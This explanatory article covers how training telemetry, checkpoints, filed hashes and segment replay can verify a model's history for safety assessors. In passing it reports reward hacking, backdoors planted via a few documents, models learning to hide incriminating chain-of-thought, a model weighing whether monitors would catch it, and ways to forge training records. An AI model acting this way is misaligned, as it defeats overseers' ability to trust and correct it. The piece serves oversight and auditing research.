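# Training logs, loss curves and intermediate checkpoints as evidence about AI safety

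## What a training run records and what an assessor asks of it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random and change over weeks or months of training. During training, the developer's software logs how large the model's errors are, how strongly each batch of text affects the weights, and when the run crashed and where it resumed. It also saves copies of the unfinished model. Engineers collect the logged measurements, called training telemetry, mainly to keep an expensive run from failing, but they also matter to anyone who has to judge whether the finished model is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The run's own records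 contain much of the evidence for such a document.

### One training step

The small training run in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient example because its settings, data and intermediate checkpoints are public. The model has 1.61 billion weights. Training took 80,957 steps and about 28 days on 48 graphics processors (GPUs), and every step followed the same routine.

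The software first takes a batch of text. For most of this run a batch held 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, or 4.7 million tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position the model sees only the tokens that came before, and it assigns a probability to every one of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software then compares those probabilities with the text. The error measure is the cross-entropy loss:

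$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

Here N is the number of tokens predicted and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the text reads "They signed the treaty in Paris" and the model, after the first five words, gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25. The loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The loss would be 0.11 nats at a probability of 0.9 and 4.61 nats at 0.01, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of 11.76. OPEN-1B's final loss was 2.58 on text kept out of training, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 7.6% on the right token.

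The logged loss is an average over millions of tokens, so a large change on a few of them barely affects it. If the loss is ten nats higher than usual on each of a thousand tokens in a batch of 4.7 million, the batch loss rises by about 0.002, which is too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation between batches.

Next the software calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and the gradient norm is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. An odd batch or a fault in the code can make the norm jump, so developers usually clip the gradient, scaling it down when its norm exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1.0, a gradient of norm 2 shrinks by half and keeps its direction. The median norm in the OPEN-1B run was 0.13, and clipping occurred on only 343 steps. Donaghy and colleagues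 logged the norm before clipping, which is more useful to an assessor because a log of clipped values would record every spike at the threshold and hide its true size.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, then makes the update. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes it as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t P_t \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

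where θ stands for the weights, B for the batch, ∇L for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. P is an adjustment that depends on the optimizer. In the common Adam family it comes from two running averages kept for every weight, of its recent slopes and of their squares, and its effect is to give steep and shallow directions steps of similar size. As Donaghy and colleagues point out, the learning rate therefore determines the size of an update far more than the gradient does. A high gradient norm is a warning about the batch or the code. It does not measure how much the model changed.

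Developers vary the learning rate over the run according to a schedule. OPEN-1B's learning rate rose for 667 steps to a peak of 0.00045, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. Five of the six open models in the *K2-Horizon* family (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, instead stayed at their peak rate until pre-training ended. The schedule affects how good an unfinished model looks. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run did worse on general tasks and mathematics than models whose full schedules were 20 or 40 billion tokens long, probably because the learning rate in the longer run had not yet come down.

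A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. It always holds the weights and often the optimizer state, such as the running averages that Adam keeps. In OPEN-1B, the optimizer state takes four times the space of the weights. The K2 team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, rotated older ones out to save storage, and kept roughly one in twenty for evaluation.

To resume a run exactly as it would have continued, an engineer also needs the position in the data and the state of any random-number generator. A good release lets outsiders come close to this. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) resumed training OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from step 1,907,359 with its optimizer state intact. The software did not restore the random-number state, but this mattered little because the model uses no dropout (the random switching-off of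 units during training). By contrast, the largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion weights, began the second phase of its pre-training from weights alone. Its loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the first phase and 1.10 over the next 100. The K2 team changed the data mixture at the same moment, so the jump cannot be attributed to the missing optimizer state. A reader who knew of neither change might well mistake the jump for damage.

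### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and the log changes character from one to the next.

| Stage | What the model learns from | What the log mainly holds |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Trillions of tokens of web text, code and papers | Loss, gradient norm, learning rate, restarts |
| Mid-training | A smaller, more selective corpus, often with longer documents | The same, with benchmark scores at checkpoints |
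| Fine-tuning | Example answers, or pairs of a better and a worse answer | Loss on the answers; how often the model favours the better one |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own attempts at tasks, scored by a program or another model | Reward, length and variety of responses, transcripts |

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-weight reasoning model that took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 44 of those days, mid-training and the extension to longer documents took two or three, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took the last nine. The short stages deserve more of an assessor's attention than their length suggests, because much of the behavior users see takes shape there.

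Pre-training and mid-training logs look alike. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a typical mid-training run in which, over roughly 25,000 steps, the loss fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and the norms of the weights held steady. An auxiliary loss stayed near 1.0, a sign that the model was spreading its work evenly over its specialised sub-networks. These measurements indicate a healthy run but don't show what the model was learning. Loss values also can't be compared between stages, because each stage has its own data.

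The main number logged in reinforcement learning is the reward. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) documents a run in which benchmark scores rose together with the training reward, as developers hope. A rise in reward alone is weaker evidence, because a model can also raise its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task (reward hacking). Developers usually also log entropy, which measures how varied the model's outputs are. When the K2 team applied its mathematics recipe to its smallest model, entropy collapsed, and the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding.

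Training sometimes splits into separate runs that are later merged. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, averaged their weights into one model, and fine-tuned the result. The finished model's training history is therefore spread across several logs, including one for each specialist.

### Four questions for the records

An assessor comes to these records with four questions:

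1. Is this the true and complete history of this model?
2. Did its abilities grow as expected?
3. Did anything change abruptly, and why?
4. Did the model learn anything harmful on the way, or earn reward for it?

Thorough testing of the finished model can't fully answer any of these four questions, because a test covers one set of weights at one moment and each question is at least partly about something else. Testing alone would be less work, though, and it would cover the system people will actually use.

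During pre-training of the largest K2-Horizon model, engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, once discarding 4,217 steps. In an attempt before their released run, Donaghy and colleagues saw the gradient norm rise slowly from around step 25,000. They traced this to a fault in their attention code and fixed it for the released run. An examiner could not learn any of this from either model, because the discarded steps left nothing in its weights. Undeclared data is a more worrying omission. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance.

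To judge a model's growth, an assessor needs several comparable measurements, since a final score gives only one point on the curve. OPEN-1B's training loss was 2.56 after 150 billion tokens, 2.66 after 250 billion and 2.60 at the end, varying with the mix of text in the batches. On a fixed set of held-out text, its loss fell from 2.65 to 2.61 to 2.58 at the same points, which shows that the model improved throughout. Held-out loss, or log-perplexity, is therefore a better measure than training loss, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's release of perplexity figures for its models over time. To tell whether growth matched expectations, an assessor also needs a measure of what went into training, such as effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more hardware.

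An abrupt change during training can reverse before anyone tests for it. Partway through mid-training, the 3.7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model lost about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and 15 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. By the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores had risen above their earlier levels. Someone who tested only the finished model would have missed the drop, and so would someone who watched only the training loss, which showed no spike at the time.

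The question about harm is where I would expect final tests to do best, and they do catch a good deal.

Behavioural tests are poor at detecting when a model does the right thing for the wrong reason. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. It would have scored perfectly in any test on levels of the same design. The training set-up immediately shows that the agent could have learned either to seek the coin or to run right.

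Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If training rewards this reasoning for how it looks, a model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts, so OpenAI has a policy against grading it. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company disclosed that a new automated system had found such grading in some training runs of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's analyses found no clear loss in how well the reasoning could be monitored, which may mean the damage was small. It also means that those analyses alone would have given no reason to suspect the error. Anthropic made a similar grading mistake in around 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT,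 demonstrating inadequate processes*.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that someone who can only query a system can prove a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but no finite number of queries can guarantee, without further assumptions, that no failures remain. How hard failures are to find also depends on how the model was trained. In *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with deliberately planted hidden behaviours, models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to catch than those that had learned it from example transcripts. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, cite the same benchmark as showing that the automated auditors developers rely on largely fail against models hardened to resist them. Knowing how a model was trained therefore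 helps an auditor judge how much weight to give a test that finds no failures.

Models may also behave well because they expect inspection. OpenAI has published a reasoning trace from a model that was told not to use code for its intermediate calculations. The model considered whether anyone would know if it did, concluded that monitors would see the code run, and decided to comply, so its visible behavior was correct.

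Assessors still need to test the final model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because querying yields concrete evidence about that specific system. Even a flawless training log doesn't show how the model will answer a given user. In practice, the difficulty is getting the training records. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examines 41 model releases. All of them describe their training stages, but only two adequately report the compute used for the final run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside evaluators rarely receive even basic training documentation.

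## Obtaining the full record and checking that it is genuine

A developer that agrees to open its training records might provide a single loss curve or the history of the whole run. The K2-Horizon release of November 2026 is close to a full history. For six models, *K2-Horizon* lists 380 checkpoints, logs from 58 training runs, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code for each stage. Few commercial developers are likely to publish that much, but the release, despite some gaps, is a useful checklist for anyone negotiating access.

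### What to request

| Record | What an assessor uses it for |
|---|---|
| Loss, gradient norm and learning rate at every step, including discarded branches | Finding disturbances and seeing their true size |
| Checkpoints at known steps, with optimizer state | Testing the unfinished model; replaying a stretch of training |
| Restart and rollback log, with a reason for each entry | Working out which steps led to the final model; separating hardware faults from decisions |
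| Data order | Finding the text the model saw at a given step |
| Changes to configuration and code, with dates | Telling a deliberate change from an unexplained one |
| Evaluation results, with test settings | Following the growth of abilities |
| Reinforcement-learning transcripts, with scores | Seeing which behaviour earned reward |

The log needs a row for every step. In the first phase of pre-training for the largest K2-Horizon model, half of the loss spikes lasted four steps or fewer, so a log that kept only every hundredth step would miss most of them. Each step number also needs a phase label, because the K2 team restarted the counter when the second phase began, and the model's history contains two different steps numbered 84,114.

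Recording data order need not take much storage. The K2 team shuffled its documents with fixed random seeds, so anyone with the same files and configuration can repeat the shuffle. An assessor then needs the list of files, the seed and the position reached at each checkpoint.

Checkpoints take up the most storage. The largest model trained for 450,000 steps before mid-training, and saving every 250 steps produces about 1,800 checkpoints. The model's weights take up 758 gigabytes. If its optimizer state is four times as large, as in OPEN-1B, one complete checkpoint is about 3.8 terabytes and the whole set nearly 7 petabytes. Storage on this scale helps explain why the K2 team kept only milestones, usually one every 5,000 steps. An assessor who wants more frequent checkpoints has to ask for them before the run starts.

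Developers seem least likely to have a tidy record of their own decisions. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that they write down what they saw and what they did in response at each branch point or mid-run addition of data. (Apollo tests AI models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend.) Apollo argues that a developer who repeatedly notices and patches bad behaviour is running an optimisation process of its own. Each patch may be sensible, but enough of them can produce a model that merely stops showing the signs the developer looks for. Someone who read all the training data would still not know how many rounds of patching had taken place.

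Apollo Research notes that to interpret reinforcement-learning transcripts, a reader must also know the training objective, settings such as the number of attempts compared at a time, and whether the developer filters out bad attempts or gives them a low score. If the developer filters them out, the transcripts used to train the model will contain fewer bad attempts than the model actually made.

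### What the accepted history leaves out

After a rollback, engineers usually leave the discarded steps out of the run's accepted history, and a published loss curve may show only the segments that led to the final weights.

In the first training phase of the largest K2-Horizon model, the loss began to climb at step 84,114. It rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and had not fully recovered when engineers abandoned the branch at step 84,547. They resumed from step 82,001, and the accepted curve shows no disturbance over the same steps.

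A longer episode began near step 199,555, where the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software went back to the checkpoint at step 199,500 and tried again, ten times in all. Six of the attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within a few steps of it. Training got past this point only after engineers went back to step 196,000. Trouble recurred later, and the software resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 ended it. The accepted history shows only one pass through these steps, so a reader could not tell from it how many attempts were made. Erased branches contain 69% of that phase's spikes, a figure *K2-Horizon* can report only because the team kept those branches' logs. A single rollback of the 7-billion-weight model discarded 22,124 steps, or about 440 billion tokens of training.

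Erased steps contribute nothing to the final weights, but choosing which branch to keep is still a form of selection. Here the criterion was mostly the training loss, which seems harmless. If a developer rolled back whenever a safety test came out badly, it would be selecting for models that pass that test, and the accepted history would show a model that had never failed it.

Even this release is incomplete. The K2 team did not run its tracked benchmarks on the largest model during the first phase of pre-training, which covered 7 trillion tokens. The smallest model's first round of reinforcement learning on mathematics has no logged duration, because that stage arrived as a finished checkpoint. For mid-training and post-training, the team released the data-generation pipelines. Rerunning them would probably produce similar text but not the same batches, in which case an outsider could not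 exactly repeat a step from those stages.

### Tying the record to the model

A record can look complete and still be false. The developer might have edited problems out of the log afterwards, left out a stretch of training or supplied the log of a similar run that had fewer problems.

The easiest check is whether a log matches a checkpoint. The assessor loads, for example, the checkpoint saved at step 200,000, runs the next batch through it and calculates the loss. The result should agree with the logged value for that step, apart from small rounding differences. A match means that the log, the batch and the weights belong together at that point, but it doesn't show how the weights were produced.

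The transition between training stages can be just as easy to check. Mid-training of the largest K2-Horizon model started from the average of four checkpoints, saved 1,500 steps apart at the end of pre-training. Those starting weights don't match any step in either log, but anyone who has the four checkpoints can recompute the average and compare it with the starting weights.

#### Filing hashes during the run

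To rule out later editing, the developer has to commit itself while training is under way. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the file. A change to a single bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The procedure would run as follows:

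1. Before training, the developer hashes the code, the configuration, the list of data files and the random seed, and sends the hashes to an outside party.
2. Whenever the software saves a checkpoint, it hashes that file together with the log rows since the previous checkpoint and the hash of the checkpoint from which training continued.
3. The developer sends the new hash straight away, and the outside party records the date.
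4. At the assessment, the developer produces the files. The assessor hashes them again and compares the results with the filed values.

In symbols, each filed value is

$$h_t = H(h_{\text{parent}} \,\|\, c_t \,\|\, \ell_t)$$

where H is the hash function, c the checkpoint, ℓ the log rows and ‖ means joining files end to end. The parent term takes care of rollbacks. If engineers return to step 82,001, the next filed hash has an earlier parent, and the hashes of the abandoned branch remain with the outside party. The developer can no longer pretend that the branch did not exist. Filing also gives away almost nothing, because nobody can recover a checkpoint from its hash.

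A record that was false when first filed would pass all these checks. So would a true record of one run if the developer did further training elsewhere and filed nothing about it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes closing that gap with chips that save occasional fingerprints of the weights in their memory. An inspector could later ask the developer to account for those fingerprints.

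An assessor also has to check that the model people use was made from the final checkpoint. The K2 team released 23 quantized builds, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. Quantization changes the hash, so the assessor has to repeat the conversion or compare each build's outputs with the checkpoint's.

#### Replaying a segment

Hashes recorded during training let the assessor check whether the developer has since changed its records. To test whether those records were accurate in the first place, the assessor replays part of the training. This means taking a stored checkpoint with its optimizer state, training it on the logged batches with the logged settings, and comparing the result with the next stored checkpoint.

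The two will almost never be identical, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs and between types of chip. The small differences feed into the next step and grow. The assessor must therefore accept a replay that lands near the stored checkpoint:

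$$\lVert \hat\theta_{t+k} - \theta_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta$$

θ stands for the stored weights, θ̂ for the replayed ones, k for the number of steps and δ for the tolerance. The tolerance has to be larger than ordinary rounding noise and much smaller than the distance between two separately trained models. No single value will suit a whole run. When the K2 team resumed repeatedly from step 199,500, one of the six attempts that got far enough did not spike where the others did. *K2-Horizon* does not explain why, but correct replays of an unstable stretch can apparently end up far apart, so an assessor should set the tolerance from several replays of the same segment before calling a mismatch suspicious.

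Replay takes so much compute that an assessor can check only a sample of segments. If a fraction f of the segments are false, the chance that n randomly chosen replays include at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a run with 1,800 segments of 250 steps, about 30 replays give a 95% chance of catching a record that is 10% false, using less than 2% of the original compute. If the record is 1% false, the same chance takes about 300 replays, or a sixth of the run. If the developer altered a single segment, 30 replays have less than a 2% chance of hitting it. If only milestone checkpoints are available, each replay is 20 times as long, and 30 of them would repeat a third of pre-training. Random replay is therefore good at catching wholesale fabrication but likely to miss a small, well-placed change, so an assessor would do well to use some of the replays on segments next to rollbacks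 and data changes.

#### Proof-of-learning and its successors

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned replay into a formal protocol so that the rightful owner of a stolen model could prove having trained it. During training, the owner saves checkpoints, the order of the data, hashes of the data and the settings. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, then replays the segments in which the weights moved furthest, because a forged history is expected to contain implausibly large jumps. On image classifiers, honest replays landed much closer to the stored checkpoints than independently trained models did. The paper argues that a convincing forgery would take at least as much work as real training.

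Two papers soon undermined that argument by showing how to forge records that pass verification. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, made small changes to the training examples so that replayed updates fell within the verifier's tolerance of invented checkpoints. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), several of whom had helped design the original protocol, found attacks that needed less computation. A forger who knows that the verifier replays only the largest updates can supply a few genuine large ones and invent the rest. A forger can also divide the path to the stolen model into steps small enough to fit within the tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a protocol secure without a better theory of how neural networks train.

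These attacks are less damaging to a safety assessment than they first appear, because they help a thief who has the final weights but no training history. A developer under assessment trained the model and has a real history, so it has little reason to fabricate an entire run. The greater temptation is to omit or alter a small part of the record, and a check with a loose tolerance lets small changes through.

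*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check which data a model was trained on. A model does slightly better on text it has just seen than on comparable text from earlier or later in the run. If a developer says it trained the model on certain documents between two checkpoints, an assessor can look for that temporary advantage. Its absence suggests that the model was not trained on them at that point. The method also ties the random seed to a commitment made in advance, so that the developer can't choose a convenient data order. It caught all the proof-of-learning attacks known at the time. It is much better at exposing declared data that was never used than at exposing undeclared data, because an assessor can't test for text without having it. A handful of documents that plant a backdoor would be very hard to find this way.

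Exact replay would help with this, since even one undeclared document would then almost certainly change the hash. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer calculates at higher precision than necessary, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded values close to a rounding boundary. An auditor with a different type of GPU can then reproduce the run bit for bit. However, the largest language model tested had only 117 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. *Verde* (Arun and colleagues, 2025), from the company Gensyn, makes results match across chips by fixing the order of arithmetic operations. If two parties still disagree, they search for the first operation where their results differ, and a referee recalculates only that one. Exact replay would also ease the storage problem, because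 a developer could delete a checkpoint and keep only its 32-byte hash, which an assessor could still check by replaying the run.

Reinforcement learning complicates replay because the model produces its own training data by random sampling. An assessor can repeat the weight updates from stored transcripts, but also has to verify that the stated checkpoint generated them. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that comes close to verifying this. It stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity alongside its output, which takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. When training its INTELLECT-2 model, the developer Prime Intellect used this method to check transcripts from computers it did not control.

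### Who gets access now

An outsider cannot do any of this without the developer's cooperation, and until recently outside testers mostly received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo gives the example of an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident arose much earlier in development than any test of a final checkpoint.

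Apollo Research's remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works within the company with access like an employee's. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that several frontier developers committed to the idea in September 2026, but warns that the commitments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect decisions.

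OpenAI has since provided a first test of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert the people and systems that control them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists the absence of such an incentive as the first of four claims a developer must be able to make. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that claim without training records.

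The terms Mowshowitz quotes provide fairly broad access to records. Apollo is to receive selected checkpoints, relevant training data and the records of interventions during training. METR can sample checkpoints and transcripts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Mowshowitz argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September, because OpenAI decides which resources each assessment needs. The quoted lists mostly cover reinforcement learning and internal use. The pre-training loss log and the history of rollbacks are not listed, so an assessor who wants them will probably have to ask for them by name.

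Access is of little use if the developer has kept no records. The journalist 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases for reinforcement learning, developers should store the transcripts of agents in training, evaluation and internal use so that nobody can alter them, and auditors should get enough access to verify the safety case. The storage rule as reported covers transcripts, so it would not obviously prevent anyone from erasing a branch of pre-training.

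Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a broader plan called "eyes on everything". Anthropic intends to keep logs of all critical AI-development activities in one place and have AI systems search them for security threats, suspicious conduct by people or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles. The plan is part of a roadmap of public targets, not hard commitments. The policy also warns that once AI systems do much of the research, they might manipulate the evidence about their own safety. That seems a good reason to send hashes to someone outside the company, where neither an employee nor a model on the company's network could change them.

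### Objections to opening the record

Developers worry mainly about revealing trade secrets. Apollo Research separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data or millions of reasoning transcripts, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as an algorithmic trick. Bulk material is fairly easy to protect because evaluators work on the developer's machines, which limit how much data can leave. Evaluators can't unlearn a trick, so the usual protection for that kind of secret is a non-disclosure agreement. Apollo points out that financial auditors and chip factories routinely handle comparable secrets. It also suggests starting with an old run, or with only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. I find this persuasive for transcripts but less so for pre-training logs, because the learning-rate schedule and data mixture are secrets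 that fit into a few sentences.

Cryptography might one day remove the conflict between checking a training record and keeping it confidential. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents one for training, but generating the proof took about 15 minutes per training step for a network of 10 million weights.

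Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees them can train on them, knowingly or not. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that any workable arrangement must protect both sides. This is difficult under the lightest form of access that Apollo proposes, in which the evaluator sends its tests to the developer and gets the transcripts back. The developer sees the tests, and it also has to run an outsider's code on its own systems.

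Giving more people access also gives spies and thieves more ways to get in. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) accept this and still argue for going beyond black-box testing, with technical safeguards for both the evaluators and the developer's data. Working on site in a secured environment, as OpenAI's assessors do, reduces the risk, but the assessors then have to check the developer's records on computers the developer supplies. Filing hashes of the records elsewhere during the training run would make that dependence less worrying.

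Delay is a weaker objection to studying training records than to running final tests. Final tests hold up a release, but an assessor can study the records while training continues.

The remaining difficulty is independence. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than a hundred people, calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer, accept no payment that depends on their findings, be protected against retaliation, and have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work. OpenAI's pilot partly meets these conditions. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Apollo has agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.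 Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Under those terms, an assessor is in a much stronger position with a log whose hashes someone else holds than with only an engineer's word that a rollback took place.

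## Judging the loss curve against what was expected

Developers usually forecast the loss of a large training run before starting it. They train a series of small models, measure how the loss falls as the models get larger, and extend the trend to the size they intend to build. An assessor can then compare the actual loss curve with the forecast. A final loss of 2.3 means little unless the assessor knows that the developer expected 2.2. The assessor also needs evidence that the forecast predates the run, because a trend fitted afterwards will naturally agree with the result. To provide this, the developer can file a hash of the forecast before training, along with hashes of the code and data.

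### Predicting the final loss

The forecast relies on a scaling law, a regularity in how loss falls as training grows. A simple version is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where C is the compute used for training. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The developer finds E, A and α by fitting the formula to the small runs.

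Suppose three small models, trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, finish at losses of 3.40, 2.90 and 2.60. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.50 and the second by 0.30, 60% as much. If that ratio holds, each further tenfold increase leaves 60% of the reducible loss, the part above E. This gives α = 0.22, E = 2.15 and A = 1.25. For a run of 10,000 units, the forecast loss is 2.15 + 1.25 × 0.6⁴, or 2.31.

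If the third small model had finished at 2.61 instead of 2.60, the forecast would have been 2.34. A different random seed could plausibly change a small run's final loss by 0.01, and the extrapolation here triples that difference. For this reason, developers fit the curve to more than three runs, and an assessor should ask for the forecast's range as well as its central value.

Converting a miss into effective compute makes its size easier to judge. Under the original fit, a model that finished at 2.34, a miss of 0.03, would have used 10,000 units of compute to get a result that about half as many should have given. This close to the floor, even a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

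Developers can spend the same compute on a larger model or on more text, so many use a version with separate terms for the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The assessor should check that the small runs cover the ratio of training tokens to weights used in the run being judged. A curve fitted to models trained on 20 tokens per weight is unreliable for predicting the loss of a model trained on thousands per weight.

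A scaling law also holds only for the kind of data behind it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Because the models had learned from different text, comparing their losses on one fixed set would have been misleading, so Patel and Han used benchmark scores. At a small budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data raised compute efficiency 12-fold, and better models and training methods raised it 3.7-fold. If larger runs follow the same pattern, much of the progress in pre-training comes from changes in data, which make losses hard to compare.

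### Comparing the whole curve

A forecast of the final loss is little help in the middle of a run. For that, an assessor needs to know what the loss should be after a quarter or half of the training, and small runs can supply this too once their curves are on a common scale:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(x) - E}{L(1) - E}$$

Here x is the fraction of the run's compute used so far, so L(1) is the final loss and every normalised curve ends at 1. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that these curves were nearly identical across model sizes when each model received the amount of training that made best use of its compute. Subtracting the estimated irreducible loss, as in the formula, gave the closest match.

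Suppose the small model that finished at 2.60 had a loss of 2.78 halfway through. Its normalised loss at that point was 0.63/0.45, or 1.4. The large model, with a forecast final loss of 2.31, should then be at about 2.38 halfway. If it is at 2.40 instead, its normalised loss is above 1.5, and the engineers have a reason to look for a fault with half the budget left. The calculation depends on the forecast because they don't yet know the final loss. A wrong forecast stretches or squashes the entire curve, whereas a fault that starts partway through bends it from that point on.

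Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, applied the idea to families of language models and found that the curves coincide when the developer sets the optimizer correctly for the amount of data. In their Celerity models, they fixed the number of tokens per weight and tuned how quickly the optimizer forgets old updates. The curves lined up for these models but not for the older Llama 2 family, in which both quantities vary. Bergsma and colleagues recommend treating deviation from the common curve as a sensitive early sign of training faults, and they also use the curve to stop unpromising trial runs early.

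The K2 team tested this at production scale. It trained four of its models, ranging from 3.7 to 36 billion weights, on the same 22 trillion tokens with settings scaled together, and *K2-Horizon* reports nearly identical normalised curves. One of the four is sparse, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. Tokens per weight varied from about 600 to about 5,800, so the method seems to work across a wider range than Celerity's design allowed. The four models include two pairs, and the models within each pair saw identical batches. This helps trace faults, because an odd batch should disturb both models in a pair, while a hardware failure should disturb only one.

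The flagship had no closely comparable model to judge its loss curve against. It was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases with different data, so the loss curves of the other four models are at best a rough guide to what to expect. Other developers probably face the same problem, since the largest run usually departs furthest from earlier training recipes.

Agreement across a family also can't reveal a fault the whole family shares. If all the models trained on the same leaked test questions, or with the same faulty data filter, their curves could still match perfectly.

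### When a run misses its forecast

A miss in either direction has several possible causes, and the assessor can often separate them by measuring the loss on other text.

| What the records show | Likely cause | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Training and held-out loss both drift above the forecast | A bug, or a badly chosen learning rate | Run the same code on a small model with a known result |
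| Held-out loss is below the forecast, but training loss is not | Test text leaked into the training data | Measure loss on text written after the data was collected |
| Loss is below the forecast on new text too | A better method, or more compute than declared | Train small models with and without the claimed improvement |
| Loss shifts abruptly at a stage boundary | A different data mixture | Test the checkpoints on either side with the same text |

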